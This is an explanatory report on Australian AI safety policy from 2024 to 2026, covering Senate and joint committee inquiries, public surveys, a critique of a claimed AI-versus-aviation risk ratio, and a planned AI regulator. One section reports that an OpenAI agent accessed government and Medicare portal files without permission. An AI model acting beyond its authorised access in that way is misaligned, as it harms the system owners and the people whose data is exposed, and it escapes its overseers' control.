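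The difference could affect what a law requires. Senators worried about copyright and privacy would want companies to disclose their training data, but that would do little to reveal whether a model could help somebody make a chemical weapon. Finding that out takes tests designed for the purpose. The committee wanted stricter testing for general-purpose models and more transparency and accountability, but it did not specify the tests.

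None of the 13 recommendations calls for an AI Safety Institute, although the committee acknowledged that several participants had asked for one. Ten of them cover Australia's own AI industry, workers' rights, copyright, automated decisions and data centres. In their additional comments, the Australian Greens regretted the lack of an overarching strategy and asked for one, but not for an institute. Only Pocock asked for such a body, recommending that the government fund a "national AI safety centre" in the next federal budget, though he did not name a sum. He also recommended that the government introduce legislation for the guardrails in the next sitting period.

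The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, opposed much of the plan. In their *Dissenting report*, they called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges and the government's inaction "a disgrace". But they regarded an AI Act as a last resort, only for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill, because they thought such an Act would inevitably harm productivity. Three industry and professional bodies had told the inquiry that existing laws already covered many uses of AI or could be adapted to cover them.

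McGrath and Reynolds also thought the law did not need to name general-purpose models, because sufficiently robust principles would capture any high-risk use. That would be true if everyone agreed on how to apply the principles, but a company could argue that its model is a neutral tool and that only some of its customers' uses are risky. Naming the models in the law would settle that dispute in advance. The senators proposed no alternative recommendations, as the Australian Government noted in its 2026 reply to the committee.

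## The AI Safety Institute and the policy debate of 2025 and 2026

The Senate committee had asked for a dedicated AI Act, but in 2025 the government moved away from compulsory rules. In August the Productivity Commission, a federal body that advises on economic policy, recommended AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort". It preferred existing laws that apply to any technology and opposed mandatory guardrails because they might discourage innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. Tim Ayres, the new industry minister, urged Australia in September to "lean in" to AI. On 29 October he told business leaders that the government would rely on voluntary frameworks, according to *Australia's AI policy vacuum* (2025), an article on John Menadue's opinion website.

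The same website's author page for Noetel, dated 13 November 2025, says his mission includes reducing the worst risks from advanced AI. The requests he made in an article that month are unconfirmed. He replied to the commission in January 2026, in an article based on the second edition of SARA.

### Trust as a reason to regulate

SARA 2025 had 933 respondents, about 200 fewer than the first edition. The team compiled its technical report on 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel does not explain in his article how the team recruited respondents or weighted their answers, so it is unconfirmed whether the two editions used the same method.

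Noetel accepted that badly designed rules could slow innovation, but he argued that the commission had misunderstood what holds people back from using AI. Only 23 per cent of survey respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 32 per cent gave distrust of those companies as a barrier to using it. When respondents had to choose, 74 per cent worried that the government would regulate too little and 26 per cent that it would regulate too much. The question had no option for people who expected the government to get it about right, but 83 per cent also said that regulation already lagged behind the technology.

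He therefore asked for mandatory safety testing of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. Nine in ten respondents said these safeguards would increase their trust in AI. He also welcomed the government's plan for an AI Safety Institute. He cited the European Union's 2024 law and California's rules for the most advanced models as evidence that other governments had gone further.

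In March 2024 Noetel and his co-authors had argued mainly that the public was afraid and the government should respond. Now he argued that the government would not get the adoption it wanted without regulation, much the same case Greg Sadler had made in 2024. Noetel's new list of demands was also narrower, leaving out corporate liability and public money for safety research. He noted that aviation, nuclear power and medicines all have their own regulation, but did not explicitly ask for a new regulator.

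The evidence that safeguards would increase adoption is weaker than the evidence that people want them. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and someone can trust a product more without using it more. Privacy was the most common barrier, and testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon would not address privacy concerns. People also use tools they have doubts about. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports the payroll company ADP's finding that 44 per cent of Australian workers used AI several times a week, but only 13 per cent expected it to improve their job responsibilities over the coming year. Some may have had little choice, since workers told a parliamentary committee that managers often imposed AI on them.

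Other campaigners used the same argument. Macdonald wrote in *Government light touch regulation* that the government would need more than a hands-off approach if it wanted Australians to trust AI. She was concerned about harm in the workplace, which Noetel's four safeguards would barely affect. On 14 May 2026 the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, brought experts to Parliament House to meet politicians including Ayres and the Deputy Prime Minister. It reported on the meeting in *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026).

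### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation. He contrasts this with the 94 per cent of respondents who expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial flights. He writes that a flight carries a 1-in-30-million risk of death and that aviation kills about 150 people a year. For AI, he cites forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 to 12 per cent. AI researchers and company chiefs gave estimates of 2 to 25 per cent.

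Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day suggests that he got the figure of 4,000 by comparing deaths per year. Four thousand times 150 deaths is 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day, which would fill five airliners with roughly 330 people each. The figure cannot come from dividing one probability by the other, because 2 per cent is 600,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million. That ratio would also mean little, since one risk covers a single flight and the other about 75 years.

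Getting from a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe to 600,000 deaths a year requires an assumption about how many people the catastrophe would kill, which he does not give in the article. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *D* the number of deaths it would cause, and *T* the number of years in the forecast, then the expected number of deaths per year is *pD*/*T*, and the ratio to aviation is

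*pD* / (150 × *T*).

With *p* = 0.02 and *T* = 75, a ratio of 4,000 requires *D* to be 2.25 billion, more than a quarter of the people alive today. Noetel also says that AI experts put the risk at 30,000 times that of aviation. If that figure rests on the 12 per cent estimate, *D* is about 2.8 billion. The two values of *D* are close enough to suggest a common method, perhaps one that combines a small chance of extinction with a larger chance of lesser disasters. The ratio depends heavily on the assumed death toll. At 2 per cent, AI would be about 1,400 times as deadly as aviation if a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, and about 14,000 times if it killed everybody.

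The calculation makes sense as a comparison of expected deaths per year, but AI has no equivalent of a risk per flight. Passengers take on the risk of flying when they board, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used a chatbot. That difference helps Noetel's case for regulation, because nobody could opt out of the danger.

The plane crash figure also comes from counting actual deaths, whereas forecasters have to judge the chance of an event that has never happened. The comparison to daily crashes suggests a steady toll, but the forecast describes a small chance of a very large number of deaths. Noetel calls this the risk that Australians "currently face", but it is an estimate of the total risk by 2100 and does not show how much of that risk falls in 2026.

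It is also unclear what kind of AI respondents had in mind. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as an aeroplane may be thinking of a medical chatbot or a self-driving car, and the question's exact wording is unconfirmed. Their other answers suggest that many would accept far more risk than they do when flying. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would accept it, at least 44 per cent of respondents both expected AI to be as safe as aviation and would take a risk 2,000 times higher by Noetel's method. The ten-year delay that 80 per cent supported would cut the risk to 0.5 per cent, still 1,000 times the aviation standard by the same method.

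These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because people can reasonably accept more danger for a bigger benefit. But they make the 94 per cent figure a poor guide to how much catastrophic risk the public would tolerate. Noetel can justify safety testing without that figure, since a 2 per cent chance of billions of deaths is reason enough if the forecasters are even roughly right.

### Two polls from 2026

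Other polls also found Australians worried about AI, but the proportions varied. In the Lowy Institute's 2026 poll, 64 per cent said the risks outweighed the benefits. The Minderoo Foundation's Safe AI Campaign found that 46 per cent held this view in a survey that ran from 20 to 28 January, according to *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026). The campaign's summary nevertheless says that "most" Australians held it.

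The answer options in each poll may explain much of the 18-point difference. Lowy's two main answers add up to 98 per cent, so almost nobody was undecided. Minderoo's figure leaves more room for people who thought the risks and benefits were about equal or did not know. The rise in Lowy's figure since 2024 is therefore better evidence of growing concern than any comparison between the two polls.

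The results on regulation are closer. In the Minderoo survey, 69 per cent preferred strict rules to minimal ones, and in SARA 2025, 72 per cent wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Both organisations want stronger rules and may have worded their questions to favour them, but wording alone is unlikely to have produced majorities this large.

Only 9 per cent of Minderoo's respondents had heard of the new AI Safety Institute or the government's national plan for AI, and such safeguards cannot increase trust among people who do not know about them.

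### The institute and the National AI Plan

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, the day before the SARA team compiled its report, so the finished report cannot have prompted the decision. Ministers could, however, have seen earlier results.

The institute was to start work in early 2026, give guidance on AI risks, and join an international network of similar bodies. It would complement existing laws and pass on some of its advice through the National AI Centre, despite Sadler's doubts about that body. A union leader quoted in techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* welcomed it as a "vital tool for all regulators" and stressed the need to test models, many of which come from overseas. On that description, the institute would find problems and existing regulators would act on them. The institute met the campaigners'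 main 2024 request but had the same enforcement gap as their proposal.

The National AI Plan, which followed on 2 December, did not fill that gap. The government promised more power for regulators and continued work on privacy law, and said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if AI caused harm. In its *Media Release* (2025), Digital Rights Watch dismissed these as aspirations rather than concrete commitments and called for separate AI legislation. The group's examples of harm included racial and gender bias in health care, the kind of problem Noetel's work emphasises less. In comments collected by Scimex (2025), Akhtar, who has studied automated financial advice, warned that AI monitoring could erode workers' rights and said the plan still relied on investment and guidance.

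In February 2026, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), said in UNSW's *Dangerously unprepared* that regulating AI would be "a real vote winner" and that politicians' reluctance surprised him. He thought social media should have taught them what happens when governments don't regulate a powerful technology.

On 1 April 2026, more than a year after the Senate committee's final report, the government tabled its response in the House of Representatives. It described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the internet, that could reshape productivity and public services, and said it wanted a transition from which "every person benefits". By then the government had set its course in the National AI Plan, and the mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024 had not become law.

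### The change of policy in July 2026

Three and a half months later, the Prime Minister reversed course. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese (2026) promised national AI standards with the force of law. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and the government expected to introduce a bill in early 2027. According to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, the plan also covered data centres' energy use and payment for Australian artists whose work companies use to train AI.

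Like Walsh, Albanese compared AI to social media. In a passage quoted in GetUp's *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), he asked his audience to imagine the difference if the world had limited social media when it first understood the risks. CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) reports that he also compared AI's effect on society to that of commercial air travel a century ago. He was describing how much AI would change society, whereas Noetel compared death rates, and nothing shows that Albanese took the idea from Noetel.

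Ministers accepted Noetel's premise that safety and adoption are linked, even while they relied on voluntary measures. In a joint release on AI safety priorities that month, the Australian Government, citing the National AI Plan, said Australians must have confidence in AI's safety before the country could fully realise its benefits. Ministers disagreed with Noetel about how much compulsion it would take to create that confidence.

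Greens senator David Shoebridge and opposition leader Angus Taylor both criticised the Office of AI. Shoebridge objected that it would have no legal powers of its own, and called it "a single door in his office", according to SBS. Taylor said it would create more bureaucracy and hinder AI adoption. Shoebridge was right that an office inside a department cannot enforce rules that do not yet exist, but the government had also promised legislation. Taylor's objection depends on what the standards require, because a rule that applied only to frontier model developers would cost most Australian businesses little, while a duty on every company that used AI could cost them a great deal.

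### The joint committee and the Medicare breach

The opposition also wanted Parliament to examine AI. On 20 August 2026, Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support for what they called the opposition's initiative. According to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*, the committee would examine AI's effects on security, productivity and living standards, and whether existing laws were adequate.

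The public had until 14 September to make submissions, 25 days after Parliament created the committee. The GetUp petitioner thought this far too short for 14 terms of reference and suspected that the two major parties, which held all but one of the committee's seats, had already agreed on the findings. Noetel had complained in 2024 about a consultation that lasted a few days longer. The public record does not establish whether he made a submission or gave evidence to the joint committee.

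That September, OpenAI told the government that one of its AI agents, a system that can act on a computer by itself, had entered government websites without permission in June. The sites included a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). OpenAI said the breach was unintentional.

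The incident gave the committee a local example of an AI system escaping its developer's control, although nobody died and the harm was far smaller than the catastrophes Noetel warns about. The public did not learn of the breach for about three months, which showed why a government might want compulsory reporting. On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to let security agencies see new models early, as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would not bind companies that train their models elsewhere.

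Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had apologised to the committee earlier that month and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Walsh said in *The Guardian* that the members had been too gentle with Kwon. When Walsh appeared on 21 October, Senator Jonathon Duniam demanded to know why he had not given the committee tougher questions beforehand, according to *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026).

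### The proposed regulator

On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It would enforce the promised standards on every frontier AI company that wanted to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). The regulator was a response to OpenAI's breach of a government portal, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports. But Albanese had promised legislation in July, before the public knew about the breach, so the breach cannot explain the whole change of policy.

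The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, but did not publish the findings. The AI Safety Institute worked on the review with cyber security officials, the Office of AI and other agencies, which is the clearest public example of its early work. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. Another measure under consideration was a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harm. Accepting the reporting recommendation commits the government only to considering the requirement, but The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes it as settled policy.

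*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) lists rapid incident reporting and independent evaluation of models among the planned duties. Despite the article's title, these duties were not law, and the government had not yet specified the penalties.

| Noetel's request in January 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI Safety Institute | Created; helped review the Medicare breach |
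| Mandatory safety testing and independent audits | Independent evaluations planned; details unsettled |
| Incident reporting | Planned, with a bill due in early 2027 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No specific commitment confirmed |

Independent evaluation could satisfy all or only part of Noetel's request for testing and audits. An evaluator who receives a finished model can test whether it helps with a cyber attack, but an auditor would also need to see how the company trained the model and whether the company followed its own safety rules. The bill will have to specify how much access companies must give and whether the regulator can block a model that fails.

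The joint committee published its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported the regulator and asked for a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, as Dynamic Business reports. Other recommendations covered copyright, consultation with workers, and help for small businesses adopting AI. The government had not yet replied.
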